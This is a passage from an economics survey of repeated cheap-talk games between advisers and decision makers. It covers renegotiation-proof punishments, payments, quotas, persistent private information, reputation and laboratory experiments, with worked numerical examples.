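#### Compromises that survive

To be able to punish the advocate, the politician has to normally concede something. Suppose they agree that she will choose a decision a small amount c above the state. Her loss in Example A is then c², and the advocate's is (0.1 − c)².

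The receiver loses least from punishing a lie if she follows the sender's reports exactly up to a cap and refuses to go above it. She expects him to report truthfully during the punishment, and any new lie restarts it. If the cap is 1 − z, her loss is z³/3. If he exaggerates by 0.1 wherever the cap allows, his loss is (z + 0.1)³/3. The punishment is credible if her loss is no greater than in normal times, and it works if even his best lie leaves him worse off than in normal times.

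A concession of 0.02 is too small to make the punishment effective. The receiver's normal loss is 0.0004, so she cannot credibly set the cap below 0.894. Under that cap, the sender would lose 0.0029 by exaggerating, which is less than the 0.0064 he loses when he reports honestly. With a concession of 0.031, she can lower the cap to about 0.857. He then loses 0.0048 from his best lie, the same as he loses from honesty in normal times. Any concession above 0.031 makes the punishment effective.

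The politician's concession also has an upper limit, because she too must be deterred from breaking the bargain. While she is being punished, the advocate has to do at least as well as usual. Whatever he tells her, she can choose the decision she likes best given that information, and with squared losses her payoff is then at least as high as his would be under any decision. She can therefore always get at least what he normally gets, so a punishment can hurt her only if she normally gets more than he does. This requires her concession to be less than half the bias.

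In Example A, the decisions that pass the test are those between θ + 0.031 and θ + 0.05. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that these are the only efficient outcomes that pass when the players are very patient. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The decision at the upper end of the range has the highest joint payoff.

If the advocate overstates every state by 0.031 and the politician pretends to believe him, the pair reach the same decisions as they would with an honest report and an open concession.

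#### The effect of bias

Under the folk theorem, the politician can get her ideal payoff however biased her adviser is. Under the renegotiation test, which requires threats to be credible, a more biased adviser leaves her worse off. The table applies Kivinen and Kuzmics's conditions to several biases, assuming patient players and equally likely states.

| Bias | Smallest concession she must make | As a share of the bias | Her loss | Her loss from talk alone |
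|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 0.00002 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.31 | 0.0010 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.23 | 0.0048 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0.0084 | 0.083 |
| Without limit | 0.130 | 0 | 0.0169 | 0.083 |

Even with an extremely biased adviser, the receiver loses only about a fifth of what she would lose without advice. Her concession grows with the adviser's bias but levels off, because a cap also hurts a very biased adviser more, so she needs to concede less to make the cap effective.

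Kivinen and Kuzmics also consider an official who wants the highest possible decision in every state. Talk alone conveys nothing in that case. In the politician's best credible agreement, she learns the exact state and sets her decision a fixed amount above it. For the Laplace distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, that amount is about half a standard deviation, and her loss is a quarter of what it would be if she learned nothing. She has to add more when the state varies more. The punishment, a cap on her decisions, hurts her more when very high states are common, so it is credible only if she concedes more in normal times. Greater uncertainty therefore hurts her and helps the official.

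The seller from earlier sections, whose product is good with probability 0.3, illustrates this for a yes-or-no choice. A buyer who ignores him and never buys makes the right choice 70 per cent of the time. In her best credible agreement, he is honest and she buys all the good products and 23 per cent of the bad ones, so she is right 84 per cent of the time and he sells in 46 per cent of meetings. After a lie, she punishes him by believing him only 46 per cent of the time and otherwise refusing to buy. If he stays honest during the punishment, she is still right 84 per cent of the time. If he claims that every product is good, he sells no more often than under the agreement.

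More conflict sometimes helps this buyer. Her best credible result is lowest, at 83 per cent, when 59 per cent of the products are bad, and improves as that share moves in either direction. If almost all products are good, she loses little from her concessions because bad products are rare. When almost all are bad, she has to ignore him nearly all the time after a lie, but she does almost as well without advice, so a small concession in normal times is enough to make the threat credible.

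For simplicity, Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that each player sees the other's whole plan after every meeting, including any randomization. Their main theorem and their results for squared losses still hold if the players see only the actual state, message and decision. The yes-or-no case then needs a slightly weaker test, in which players renegotiate only if both gain more than some small amount.

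### Whether payments remove the objection

Agreements backed by payments are less vulnerable to renegotiation. Under Levin's approach, a breach changes only how the two players divide the gains from cooperation, so there is never an alternative future that both would prefer. The politician also doesn't need to make concessions in normal times to be able to punish, because she receives a fine when she does.

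Kolotilin and Li's scheme is weakest when someone refuses to pay a fine, because it then calls for one bad period, which does waste joint payoff. Suppose that in Example B, where cooperation adds 0.108 per period, the bad period is a silent meeting and the politician has refused a fine. If the advocate carries out the threat, he gets only his babbling payoff today but, once she pays, the whole gain from cooperation from the next meeting on. On average this is worth δ times the gain. If he forgives her, he gets his usual share of the gain starting today. He therefore prefers to carry out the threat if his usual share is below δ. The same reasoning applies to the politician when the advocate refuses.

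Both threats pass Farrell and Maskin's test if neither player's share of the gain exceeds the discount factor δ. When δ is 0.9, each player's share can be anywhere from one tenth to nine tenths. When δ is 0.5, only an equal split passes. As the players become more patient, the politician can credibly obtain nearly the whole gain, whereas without money a gap remains however patient they are.

The harshest penalties can be profitable for the player who imposes them. With a leeway of 0.75, if the advocate refuses to pay his fine, the politician punishes him with hostile decisions while he keeps paying her to believe his reports. Those payments average 0.557, and she earns 0.528 in that period after subtracting her loss from the hostile decisions. When babbling is the only punishment for breaking the agreement, the most she can get in a normal period is 0.139.

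Farrell and Maskin's test is lenient, though, because it compares only futures that the agreement itself provides for. If the pair could strike any new bargain during a bad period, they would always find one that both preferred, because they could split what the period would otherwise waste. Goldlücke and Kranz's 2013 article on renegotiation examines this problem in agreements with payments. Pearce and Stacchetti (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, still list the question of which threats can withstand renegotiation among the challenges of such agreements.

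### Advisers who never learn what was decided

All these punishments rely on feedback. The advocate must see whether the politician kept her promise, and she must find out whether he lied. A financial adviser often does not know whether a client followed his recommendation, and the client may never learn whether it was sound.

Kuvalekar and colleagues study an extreme version of this case in *Goodwill in communication*. How good the advice is and how closely the decision maker follows it both remain private. Only the past messages are known to both players, so their relationship can change only in response to what the expert has said.

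If nobody sees the receiver's decisions, she will always choose the action she likes best. Messages can still have consequences, because the sender and receiver can agree that some messages will be followed by less useful communication. A sender who chooses such a message gives up some of his future payoff, just as he would give up money by burning it. Kuvalekar and colleagues show a formal equivalence between the two situations. In the repeated game, the sender can achieve exactly what he could in a single meeting with cheap talk and burned money, if he can't burn more than the future is worth to him.

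In Example A with a discount factor of 0.9, replacing the next meeting's ordinary talk with babbling lowers the advocate's payoff by about 0.047 in today's terms. Moving the boundary between "low" and "high" from 0.3 to 0.35 would make his reports more precise, but saying "high" must then lower his payoff by 0.025. The pair can arrange this by babbling at the next meeting with probability 0.53 whenever he says "high". The politician gains 0.004 today from the better division but loses an expected 0.016 from the damage to the next meeting. The advocate loses as well. Burned money never helps an adviser with a bias above 1/22, so repetition without feedback does not help him either.

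Repetition can help when the bias is smaller, and Kuvalekar and colleagues find that it often does. But they also conclude that if an expert cannot get from a single round of talk what he would get by committing to a disclosure policy, he cannot get it from any number of rounds. Repetition adds nothing for the seller, who wants a sale whatever the quality, made no sales through talk alone, and was no better off when he burned money.

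### Counting the messages

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same seller. The sender again sees neither the decision nor his own payoff. The receiver sees only the messages, but keeps count of them.

Suppose the buyer and seller divide their meetings into blocks of 100, and in each block the buyer treats exactly 60 messages as "good" and 40 as "bad". After 60 reports of "good", she treats any further ones as "bad", and after 40 reports of "bad", she treats any further ones as "good". The seller praises every good product and three sevenths of the bad ones, as in the persuasion example. This fills the quotas on average and leaves the buyer just willing to buy.

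If the seller instead claims that every product is good, he makes 60 sales at the start of the block and none afterwards. Lying cannot change the total, and he does not care which products he sells. So he loses nothing by following the agreed policy, which gives him the 60 per cent of sales that he could previously get only with a binding promise.

Jain illustrates the result with a think tank that values reform 2 at 2 and reform 1 at 1, and prefers either to no reform. Each reform is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be good. The think tank can get at most 1 from one round of talk, as calculated by Lipnowski and Ravid's method for such senders. It can get 3/2 by being honest if the lawmaker expects it to recommend each reform half the time. A quota of two thirds for reform 2 raises this to 5/3, as much as a binding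 disclosure policy would give it.

Quotas also work for some senders who care about the state. Suppose the state in Example A takes ten equally likely values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the politician requires each report equally often. An advocate who says 0.55 when the state is 0.45 gets his favourite decision and gains 0.01. But that uses up one report of 0.55, so on another occasion he must report 0.45 when the state is 0.55, and he loses 0.03. Since he values high decisions most in high states, he does best to report truthfully every time, and she learns the state without paying him or compromising on the decision. The quota would fail with an adviser who wanted low decisions in high states, because he would gain from such swaps.

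Jain proves that when each state is independent of earlier ones, quotas can achieve every outcome the pair can sustain under the paper's equilibrium concept. The pair can sustain any outcome in which the receiver acts in her own interest and the sender cannot gain by rearranging his messages, as well as any average of such outcomes. If today's state helps to predict tomorrow's, the receiver can also test for suspicious sequences of messages, which sometimes supports outcomes that quotas alone cannot.

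#### Why the two results differ

Jain's conclusion differs from that of Kuvalekar and colleagues because they require different things of the receiver. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, under which she must make her best decision after every possible history. Suppose the seller has used up his 60 reports of "good" by the 90th meeting and then praises another product. This can happen by chance under the agreed policy, so the buyer still thinks the product is as likely to be good as any other he has praised. If "bad" runs out first, she is supposed to buy a product she knows is bad. Nobody will see whether she does, and no later reward depends on it, so she refuses. Because she won't enforce the quota against her own interest, the seller has no reason to respect it.

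Jain uses a weaker concept called uniform equilibrium. It requires only that no player can gain more than a tiny amount on average by departing from the plan, and that the same plan works for all sufficiently patient players. Enforcing the quota rarely hurts the buyer. In a block of 100 meetings, an honest seller misses his quota by about four messages on average. About half of these misses lead her to buy a product she knows is bad, and the others don't hurt her because she is indifferent about the products he praises. Her loss is about 0.02 per meeting, falling to about 0.002 in blocks of 10,000 meetings.

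So the dispute is over whether a buyer would accept a small and shrinking loss to uphold a rule. If she decides each case on its merits, the seller will learn that she doesn't enforce the quota, and Kuvalekar and colleagues' conclusion applies. An organisation can remove her discretion by making the quota a formal rule, as some universities do when they limit the share of top grades a teacher may award.

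## When the private information persists

So far, the state in each meeting has been unrelated to earlier ones. Opinion poll results, however, are usually related over time. If voters want strict gun rules this year, they will probably want them next year too. An advocate who reports honestly today therefore also gives the politician information she can use in later decisions, where he would have liked to keep his advantage. His threat to stop talking is also weaker, because she remembers what he has already told her.

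In Example A, suppose that voters never change their minds and that the politician already knows what they want. If she breaks an agreement to choose θ + 0.05, she loses the advocate's payments but can still choose θ. The compromise adds 0.005 per meeting to their joint payoff, and she gains 0.0025 by abandoning it. If a breach ends cooperation for good, the pair can sustain the compromise only with a discount factor of at least 1/3, compared with 0.015 when each meeting brings a new state.

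### Revealing a fixed state without payments

In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2013) study an expert who advises a decision maker about a fixed state over a limited number of rounds. The expert sends a message before each decision, and neither pays the other. The decision maker sees her payoffs only at the end, because she could otherwise infer the state from them.

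If every message had to cover an unbroken interval of states, the receiver would never learn the state exactly, because a sender about to reveal it would be as tempted to exaggerate as if the two met only once. Golosov and colleagues avoid this problem by having the sender group states that are far apart.

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the advocate cares only about the current decision. At the first meeting he names a group of states, such as "0.2 or 0.8" or "0.1, 0.4, 0.525 or 0.975". Every group has an average of 0.5, so the politician chooses 0.5 whichever group the advocate names, and the advocate has no reason to name the wrong one. At the next meeting he says which state in the group is true. In state 0.4 he wants a decision of 0.45. If he tells the truth, the decision is 0.4, which is 0.05 away from what he wants. The nearest lie leads to 0.525, which is 0.075 away, so he tells the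 truth. With equally likely states, this grouping works for any bias below 1/16.

The politician's expected loss from the uninformed first decision is 0.083. With ordinary talk and the same bias, she would lose about 0.016 at every meeting. Grouping is therefore better for her if they meet at least six times and she values all meetings equally.

#### An adviser who looks ahead

An advocate who is patient would abuse this scheme. In state 0.4, he would name the group that contains 0.45 and later claim that 0.45 was the true state. The first decision would be 0.5 whether or not he lied, so he would lose nothing by lying and would get his favourite decision from then on.

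To keep the sender from exaggerating, a group that leads to a better decision for him later has to lead to a worse one now. The early decisions then deter exaggeration, as payments did before. If he exaggerates slightly, he gains at the rate 2b in every later meeting, so the early decisions have to become worse for him at a matching rate. The more later meetings there are, the larger this distortion must be.

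The politician therefore has to begin with decisions that may be far from every state she still considers possible. She accepts them because the advocate has not yet told her which state in the group is the true one, and he will babble if she ever ignores a recommendation. If she knew only that the state was 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, her best guess would give her a loss of 0.09 at every later meeting. The information he withholds gives her a reason to keep following his recommendations, just as withheld information makes instalment payments possible before a single decision.

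Golosov and colleagues prove that full revelation is possible when both players value all meetings equally, provided the bias is at most 1/61 and there are enough meetings. Full revelation also requires suitable beliefs about which states are likely. The decision maker can then learn the state by period 5. However, a longer relationship does not necessarily make the early distortion negligible, because the distortion grows with the number of later meetings.

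A decision maker does better when she is much more patient than her adviser. If decisions can change at any time and the relationship is long enough, the scheme works for biases up to 1/16 and almost any beliefs, and her average loss approaches zero. Golosov and colleagues see this as a possible reason to hire consultants for short periods instead of keeping permanent advisers. They concede that their equilibria are complex and do not claim that anyone communicates this way. Ordinary advice on a lasting fact will probably reveal less than their result shows is possible in principle.

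Grouping can also help when the bias is too large for ordinary talk. In their example, a piano teacher wants a parent to spend more on lessons than the child's talent justifies. The bias is 0.256, so a single conversation would convey nothing. Over two periods, the teacher can first call the child either average or "interesting", and explain only later whether "interesting" means very good or very bad. The parent's total loss falls from 0.167 to 0.144.

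*Contracting over Persistent Information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2020) also uses information as a reward for decisions, but the informed party, a principal, can commit to a disclosure plan. The principal wants an agent to work on the principal's task and can offer only information in return. In one optimal plan, the principal stops disclosing information as soon as the agent would choose that task anyway. If that never happens, disclosure continues until the agent knows everything.

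#### When the sender always wants the same decision

A long relationship cannot help a seller whose product has a fixed quality that the buyer never observes. Suppose the product is good with probability 0.3, and the buyer decides at each meeting whether to buy. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, prove that the seller never makes a sale in this case, even if the buyer can commit to a plan for responding to the seller's reports.

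The seller will always make the report that leads to more sales, so a good product and a bad one must sell equally often. If each sells in a share V of meetings, the buyer makes the right choice with probability

0.7(1 − V) + 0.3V = 0.7 − 0.4V.

She could be right with probability 0.7 by never buying, so V has to be zero.

### Checking reports when the state changes

The receiver can discipline the sender's advice more easily if the state eventually changes. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and colleagues, 2012) models the state as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each state tomorrow depends only on today's state. Old information then gradually loses its value. The receiver also knows how often each state should occur in the long run, so she can check the sender's reports against those frequencies.

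Their main example has two states. Applied to gun control, voters want either tight or loose rules, each half the time, and the politician must choose one or the other. The payoffs, with one number chosen for illustration, are:

| | Voters want tight rules | Voters want loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses tight rules | politician 1, advocate 1.5 | politician 0, advocate 1 |
| She chooses loose rules | politician 0, advocate 2 | politician 2, advocate 2 |

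In a single meeting the advocate always prefers loose rules, so talk conveys nothing. The politician chooses loose rules and gets 1 on average.

Now suppose that the advocate and the politician meet repeatedly and that voters' wishes are independent from one meeting to the next. The players can divide their meetings into pairs. At the first meeting of each pair, the advocate reports what voters want and the politician follows his report. At the second meeting, she ignores him and makes the opposite decision to the one she made at the first.

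If voters want tight rules and he says "loose", he gains 0.5 today. But the politician will then choose tight rules at the next meeting, which are worth 1.25 to him on average instead of 2. He expects to lose 0.75 then, so he is honest if his discount factor is at least 2/3. The politician averages 1.125, more than if she ignored him.

#### What persistence does to the check

Suppose instead that voters keep the same view from one meeting to the next with probability 0.9. The penalty for a lie becomes milder, because if voters want tight rules today, they will probably still want them when the politician imposes them next time. The advocate now needs a discount factor of at least about 0.91 to keep telling the truth.

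At every other meeting, the arrangement requires the politician to do the opposite of what voters wanted last time, although they probably still want the same thing. Her average payoff falls to 0.825, so she would rather ignore the advocate and always choose loose rules.

Longer blocks with quotas, like Jain's, solve this problem. In a block of 100 meetings, the politician accepts each report at most 50 times. An honest adviser misses this quota by about four reports when states are independent. If voters keep their view with probability 0.9, he misses it by about 12, because each view tends to last for several meetings in a row. Blocks then have to be about nine times as long for the miss to be as small a share of the block as it was with independent states.

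Renault and colleagues show that when the blocks are long enough and the players patient enough, any best response by the advocate is honest most of the time. The quota is also credible, because the advocate can see the politician's decisions. She sometimes has to make a decision she expects to be wrong, but if she refuses, he stops giving information. The dispute over quotas for hidden decisions does not arise here.

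After such a breach, the politician can still use what she learned earlier, but not for long. If the advocate's last report was "tight", she chooses tight rules for another four meetings. By the fifth, the chance that voters still want them is too low, and she goes back to loose rules. If the state were fixed, the old report would remain useful for ever.

#### Which lies a frequency check can stop

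Under a quota, the advocate can lie only by swapping reports. In the example, reporting honestly in one tight and one loose year gives him 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, while swapping the reports gives him 2 + 1 = 3, so he prefers to be honest. Renault and colleagues prove that, in general, the sender must not gain from any such rearrangement. The receiver must also do at least as well as under babbling.

When there are only two states, the agreements that very patient players can sustain depend on how often each state occurs, not on how long it lasts. The same is true with more states if occasional shocks replace the current state with a fresh draw. In both cases, persistence affects only how patient the players have to be. This result does not hold if the state never changes, because the receiver has no long-run frequencies to check.

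With other patterns of change, the receiver can gain by checking the order of the reports. In one example, five states lie on a circle, and the state always moves to a neighbouring position. The sender would like to swap reports of states 0 and 1, which doesn't change how often each state is reported. But if he reports 1 when the state is 0, the next state may be 4, which cannot follow 1. He must then either report 4, which exposes the lie, or make another false report. Patient players can use this check to sustain honesty if the gain from a swap is not too large.

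#### Keeping the seller's total fixed

A quota does not work well if the seller values sales today even slightly more than later ones, because he would then use up his recommendations at the start.

Margaria and Smolin solve this problem for senders who always want the same decision and whose state changes over time. The receiver tracks the sender's total payoff and ensures that lying cannot change it. Suppose 30 per cent of products are good in the long run, and the buyer wants to buy only those. For 100 meetings she buys whatever the seller recommends. If he recommends every product, she then buys nothing for about 233 meetings, which brings his sales down to 30 per cent of all meetings. If he has sold fewer than 30, she buys extra products until he has caught up. This example ignores discounting, which their scheme takes into account.

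The seller gains nothing from lying, so he may as well be honest. An honest seller will usually be within a few sales of 30, so the corrections are short, and they take up a smaller share of longer phases. Patient players can therefore approach any outcome that gives the buyer at least what she would get without advice. As in the model of Renault and colleagues, her decisions are public, and if she breaks the agreement the seller goes back to babbling.

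The scheme works only if the seller does not care at all which products he sells. If he even slightly preferred to sell the bad ones, he would recommend those instead, and the buyer could not correct this by controlling his total sales. Margaria and Smolin acknowledge this weakness, which makes their result less reassuring about real advisers, whose preferences usually depend at least a little on the facts.

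### Paying to reveal something that lasts

Payments can still make a report about a fixed state credible. Suppose that in Example A the politician will choose d = θ at every meeting once she knows the state. The advocate must pay for his report all at once, because he has no reason to keep paying after she knows the state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent change in her decisions is worth ten times as much to him as a change in one meeting, so the price of a report rises from 0.2θ to 2θ. An advocate with limited funds may be unable to prove a fact that affects every decision, even if he could have proved the same fact when it affected only one.

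The difficulty is greater if the pair also want to cooperate after the report. Malcomson (2015), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, shows why with a model of a firm and a worker. Only the worker knows his cost of effort, which never changes. As in MacLeod and Malcomson's model, the firm rewards effort with a voluntary bonus on top of a fixed wage. Costs can vary continuously across workers, and Malcomson asks whether each type of worker can reveal his cost through his effort.

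Malcomson proves that they cannot all do so if the firm and the worker will make the best sustainable agreement once it knows his costs. The argument compares two workers with almost the same costs:

1. Suppose the relationship is not valuable enough to sustain efficient effort. Once the firm knows a worker's costs, the best agreement demands as much effort from him as he will accept. He is then indifferent between working for the bonus and taking his fixed wage, doing nothing and leaving.
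2. A slightly less productive worker who has passed himself off as the better one can also take the wage and leave. His future payoff is the same as the better worker's.
3. The better worker, if he imitates the other, can do the easier job at a lower cost in every later period. He has to give up this lasting advantage if he reveals himself.
4. To make him do so without attracting the less productive worker, the firm has to offer him a better deal today that requires much more effort.

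As the two workers become more alike, the advantage from imitation shrinks, but so does the difference in their cost of extra effort, so the required jump in effort does not shrink to zero. If the cost of effort e is e²/(2a) for a worker of productivity a, and the discount factor is 0.5, the better worker would have to work at least 41 per cent harder than an almost identical colleague who was already working at his long-run level. Separating a continuous range of workers would require a jump between every pair of neighbours, which is impossible, so some workers must remain pooled.

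Malcomson suggests this may help explain why firms put employees into a few pay grades and Toyota puts its suppliers into a few categories. The result differs from pooling in Levin's model, where a worker's costs are new in every period and full separation is always possible but sometimes not worthwhile. It also differs from the ratchet effect, in which workers hide their ability because the firm would use that knowledge to take all their future gains. Malcomson's result holds however the two sides divide those gains.

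Yang found that full separation is possible when there are only two kinds of worker, and Malcomson's argument does not apply where efficient effort is sustainable. With the same cost function and a discount factor of 0.9, it applies only to workers whose efficient output is at most 12.5 per cent above the lowest output at which a relationship is feasible. Under certain conditions, the result extends to costs that change, provided they are persistent enough.

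#### How much of this applies to advice

Malcomson's worker both knows the private fact and provides the effort, whereas an adviser only reports and pays. If the politician takes her own preferred decision after the report, the adviser has no later task to abandon, and he can use the larger one-off payment to prove every state.

A similar problem could arise if he has to keep paying her to compromise. Suppose that voters' wishes in Example B are fixed and that, after a breach, the politician always makes her favourite decision. Her temptation is always a quarter of what the first-best decision adds to the joint payoff per meeting. Once she knows the state, the pair can therefore sustain the first best in every state if the discount factor is at least 0.2.

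With less patience, the best agreement requires the advocate to promise her as much as she can trust him to pay, so he is indifferent between paying and stopping. He would prefer to stop if he had slightly overstated the state, because a high decision would be worth less to him than she believed, and to continue if he had understated it. Malcomson's workers face the same asymmetry, so exact reports would probably fail here too. This is an inference from Malcomson's argument, which does not cover advisers. With patience above 0.2, the advocate can keep some of the gain from continuing, so a small lie would not make him want to stop, and this obstacle to exact reports disappears.

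The sender and receiver could also avoid the obstacle by agreeing never to compromise after the report. But once the receiver knew the state, both would want to change that agreement.

Private information about the relationship itself can also cause trouble. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), only the party who pays knows how well she could do elsewhere. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to understate her alternatives so that the other side trusts her promises, and then to break those promises. If the other side has it, she wants to overstate her alternatives to get better terms.

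### When the adviser's motives are uncertain

The politician may also be unsure what the advocate wants. If his motives stay the same, she can learn from each report how far to trust the next, even when each is about a new poll. When the state persists, by contrast, an old report remains useful because the underlying fact has not changed.

Uncertainty about motives makes payments less reliable. The price of 0.2 per unit in Example A leads an advocate to report truthfully only if the advocate's bias is 0.1. If the politician believed every report, an advocate with a bias of 0.05 would understate the state by 0.05, and an advocate with a bias of 0.15 would overstate it by 0.05. The same report and payment could therefore come from different states.

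#### How reputation encourages honesty

In Sobel's 1985 theory of credibility, an adviser may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, who wants her to make mistakes. An enemy can tell the truth to build trust and exploit that trust later.

Suppose there are two meetings, each with two equally likely states, and the politician learns the truth after each decision. She thinks the adviser is a friend with probability 0.8. An enemy gains 1 from a wrong decision at the first meeting and k from a wrong decision at the second. If he lies immediately, he gains 1 but exposes himself. She then has to guess at the second meeting and is wrong half the time, so he expects 1 + k/2 in total. If he tells the truth first and lies later, he gets k. He prefers to begin honestly if k is more than 2.

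The politician benefits at the first meeting, where even an enemy gives good advice. But she can't tell from this advice whether he is a friend or an enemy, because a friend would have said the same. The enemy then betrays her when more is at stake.

Reputation works less well when the sender can be mistaken. Bénabou and Laroque showed in 1992 that manipulation can then persist, because the receiver cannot tell a lie from an error. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson found in 2004 that the effects of reputation are only temporary when monitoring is imperfect.

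#### How reputation destroys honest advice

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning adviser lie. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) analyzes this problem. Suppose half of all advisers are biased and always recommend looser rules. The others report the poll result, which is "loose" half the time. Hearing "loose" lowers the politician's probability that the adviser is unbiased from 1/2 to 1/3, while hearing "tight" makes her certain that he is unbiased.

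An unbiased adviser who wants the politician to listen to him later therefore has a reason to say "tight" even when voters want loose rules. If he cares enough about her later decisions, he will say "tight" whatever the poll shows, and she will learn nothing from his report.

In 2003, Ely and Välimäki described a more extreme case. An honest mechanic may avoid recommending an expensive repair, even when a car needs it, because dishonest mechanics always recommend it. Customers who expect this stop coming, so the honest mechanic can lose his business because he wants to look honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen studied advisers who want to appear well informed rather than unbiased. Kivinen and Kuzmics note that such concerns also prevent full disclosure.

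#### Rules in place of reputation

Fonseca cites the weaknesses of reputation as a reason to use fixed rules. The research agency in Fonseca's model knows the reviewer's bias, so it has nothing to learn about motives. It funds whatever the reviewer recommends, but each time a recommended project fails, there is some chance that it will never fund anything again.

Suppose half of all projects are good, the reviewer judges 80 per cent of projects correctly and wants every project funded, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agency then has to exclude the reviewer permanently after a failure with a probability of 37 per cent. An honest reviewer recommends a bad project by mistake in one period out of ten, so the agency excludes such a reviewer after about 27 periods on average. The agency still gets three quarters of the payoff it would have if it could see the reviewer's evidence directly.

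Kivinen and Kuzmics describe Fonseca's model as having a persistent state, but in the April 2026 version each project's quality is independent of that of earlier projects. Fonseca notes that a persistent state would change the analysis, because the agency would be learning about the current project and the reviewer's past lies at the same time.

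## What experiments show about repeated and paid advice

In Kolotilin and Li's model, an adviser who can pay to be believed tells the truth even in a single meeting, and a longer future mainly affects the decision. An experimenter could check this by letting pairs pay each other and varying how likely they are to meet again. For an adviser who always wants a higher decision than the receiver and the first best, the model also makes three narrower predictions:

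- His payments rise with his report.
- If the receiver is highly responsive, he reveals more when the players are more patient.
- He pools states only if some of them are high-conflict and the receiver is highly responsive.

A full test would need many possible states, payments in both directions, lasting pairs and at least two continuation probabilities, and no experiment appears to combine them all. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020) comes closest. One of its treatments combines talk, payments and repetition, but that treatment has only two states and one continuation probability, and only the receiver pays.

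Lobbying records are hard to use as evidence because contributions that grow with the policy change fit the theory but also fit a lobbyist who is buying the decision. One way to separate the two explanations would be to check whether payments continue after the lobbyist's information becomes public. They should stop if the lobbyist was paying to prove a claim, but continue if the lobbyist was paying for favours.

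### Honesty towards strangers

People often tell the truth when theory predicts they won't, even when they meet only once. In experiments since the 1990s, senders have repeatedly conveyed more information than the most informative cheap talk equilibrium allows, although they also exaggerate. Most of these experiments restricted what senders could say, which might have encouraged exaggeration. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, let subjects write in ordinary language and found that both patterns persisted.

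In *Money Talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2015) let senders communicate through words and by burning money. The working version, *Money talks?* (2011), describes an experiment in which 220 subjects played 45 periods as either senders or receivers and never met the same person twice in a row. The state was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and both players had quadratic losses. The sender chose a message and an amount of money to burn, and the receiver saw both before deciding.

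The biases were 1, 2 and 4, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. The smallest bias reproduces Example A, except that the sender burns money instead of paying the receiver. The table covers the last 20 periods, when subjects had experience.

| Bias (scale 0 to 1) | Correlation of state and decision, best talk equilibrium | Correlation observed | Senders burning money, lowest quarter of states | Senders burning money, highest quarter |
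|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 19% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 14% | 42% |

Information falls as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but it stays above the predicted level. (At a bias of 0.2 the excess is not statistically clear.)

Senders burned little money. With a bias of 0.1, full separation would require a sender in the highest quarter of states to burn 15 to 20 points, but nobody there burned more than 5. With a bias of 0.4, it would require 60 to 80 points, but only 14 per cent of senders burned more than 10. This is consistent with the theory, because Karamychev and Visser's result implies that a sender gains nothing on average from burning money at any of these biases.

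Burning money made a high message more credible. Among senders whose message was above 9, those who burned more also exaggerated less. On the original scale, each point burned raised the receiver's decision by 0.52 at the smallest bias, close to the 0.5 that theory predicts under full separation. The increase was 0.13 at the middle bias and 0.09 at the largest, below the predicted 0.25 and 0.125.

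A separate treatment with 40 subjects shows that senders understood how to signal with money. For the first 20 periods they could only burn money, and in periods 11 to 20 they burned about 1.1 points for each unit of the state, roughly half of what full separation requires. Once they could also send messages, the amount fell to about 0.1 points per unit and later almost to zero.

#### A cost of lying

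A dislike of lying can explain why cheap talk works so well. In experiments that de Haan and colleagues cite, subjects often did not lie even when lying was profitable, especially when it would cost the other person a lot.

Kartik built this into a model in 2009 by giving messages a literal meaning and reducing the sender's payoff more the further a lie is from the truth. A sender then exaggerates only until a slightly larger lie would lose him more than it gains. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so she can work out the exact state when it is low. Because messages have an upper limit, senders in high states cannot exaggerate enough to distinguish themselves from one another, and they all send the highest message.

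This model fits the data best of those that de Haan and colleagues compared. They also worked out a version in which senders in high states burn money to separate themselves. That version correctly predicts where senders burn money, but predicts much larger amounts than they burned.

The estimated cost of lying is about a third lower at the two larger biases than at the smallest, so a fixed dislike of lying does not fit the results perfectly. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to lie to someone whose interests are close to their own.

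### A repeated game with a safe option

Wilson and Vespa found that most pairs in a lasting relationship behaved much as they would under babbling, although such a relationship might be expected to make senders even more honest.

Their *Online Appendix* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019) gives the details. In each round a computer drew a good or a bad state with equal probability. The sender saw the state and recommended investing or not investing. The receiver then invested fully, partially or not at all. (Subjects saw neutral labels such as "left" and "right".)

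The sender earned $3 if the receiver invested fully, $1 if she invested partially, and nothing if she did not invest, whatever the state. The receiver earned $3 if she invested fully in the good state or not at all in the bad state, and $2 if she invested partially in either state. She earned nothing if she invested fully in the bad state or not at all in the good state.

After each round, the receiver learned the state and the sender learned the receiver's decision. The game then continued with probability 0.75, which acts as the discount factor. Subjects played 20 games and changed partners between games.

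In a single round, the receiver learns nothing from the sender's advice, because he always wants full investment. She invests partially, since investing fully would earn her only $1.50 on average. The table compares this outcome with two honest arrangements. The last column gives the discount factor needed to sustain each one if the pair return to babbling after a breach.

| Average payoff per round | Sender | Receiver | Sum | Discount factor needed |
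|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling, partial investment | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | none |
| Honest reports, no investment after "bad" | $1.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 | 0.86 |
| Honest reports, partial investment after "bad" | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 | 0.67 |

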